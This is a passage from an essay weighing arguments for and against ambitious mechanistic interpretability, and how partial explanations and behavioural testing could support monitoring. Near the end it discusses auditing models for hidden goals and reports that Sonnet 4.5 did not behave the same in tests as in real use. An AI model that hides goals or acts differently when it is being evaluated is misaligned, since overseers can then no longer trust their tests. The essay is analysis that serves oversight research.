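In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the ambitious goal is probably out of reach, whatever its uses. They note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

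Hendrycks and Hiscott compare a model to the weather. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. On this view, researchers should look for higher-level regularities, such as patterns of activity across many neurons that they can strengthen or suppress. As evidence, they note that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. That is some reason to doubt that single components are very informative, although self-repair can also hide what a component normally does.

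The argument is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but few researchers are trying to write one. A long description can be useful if people can search it, and a single behaviour can have a short explanation even in a huge model. The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has only 12 nodes, and an explanation of it doesn't have to cover anything else the model does.

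The evidence is mixed on whether short explanations reveal unusual cases. The short explanation of the circuit for closing brackets did, because the failures on long lists followed from how the mechanism works. But, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect, the short rule for the attention head that responds to years did not reveal the failure at 1987.

*The limited upside of interpretability* bases a related argument on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it. If an AI agent and its surroundings form such a process, even perfect knowledge of the agent's internals gives no general shortcut for predicting its behaviour. Coarser predictions would still be possible, just as we can predict that heating a tyre will raise its pressure without predicting the path of each molecule. According to the essay, coarser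 models have a realistic chance of making reliable predictions in new situations.

Potts is more hopeful because neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. The comparison is fair, but it supports partial explanations better than complete ones, since biologists have learned enough to cure many diseases without a complete account of any animal.

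Cammarata argues that the ambitious programme has become more feasible. If most neurons are readable, researchers can study the network itself, trace how its neurons are connected and have AI agents test many explanations. Cammarata calls the improved version of InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network they feel they mostly understand.

Goodfire's results weaken one part of the critics' case, the suspicion that a network's low-level parts have no function that people can describe. They provide less evidence about how long a full description would be or how millions of interpretable parts combine. It is also hard to compare a feeling of mostly understanding an image model with a measured score, though Cammarata is wary of reducing a network to a single number.

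### Finding a fault and ruling one out

A partial explanation may be good enough for monitoring. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, suggests that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would help if other techniques fill the gaps. On the simplest reading, such a tool catches 81 percent of what it should (0.9 × 0.9) and misses 19 percent. If a second technique were equally good and failed independently, the two together would miss only about 4 percent (0.19 × 0.19). The second technique would help much less if it missed the same concepts as the first.

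An auditor can show that a model has a hidden goal with one well-tested finding. Showing that it has none is much harder, because the goal could be in any part of the model that the explanation leaves out.

Testing the model's behaviour does not easily solve this. If a model fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests drops below 5 percent only when n reaches about 3/p. To be reasonably confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a company would need about 3 million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in both, which Sonnet 4.5 did not.

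A nearly complete explanation could in principle provide this assurance without millions of tests, and that is probably the best reason to keep working towards one. DeepMind's two examples provide little evidence about whether it is achievable, because in both the researchers already had reason to think something was wrong.
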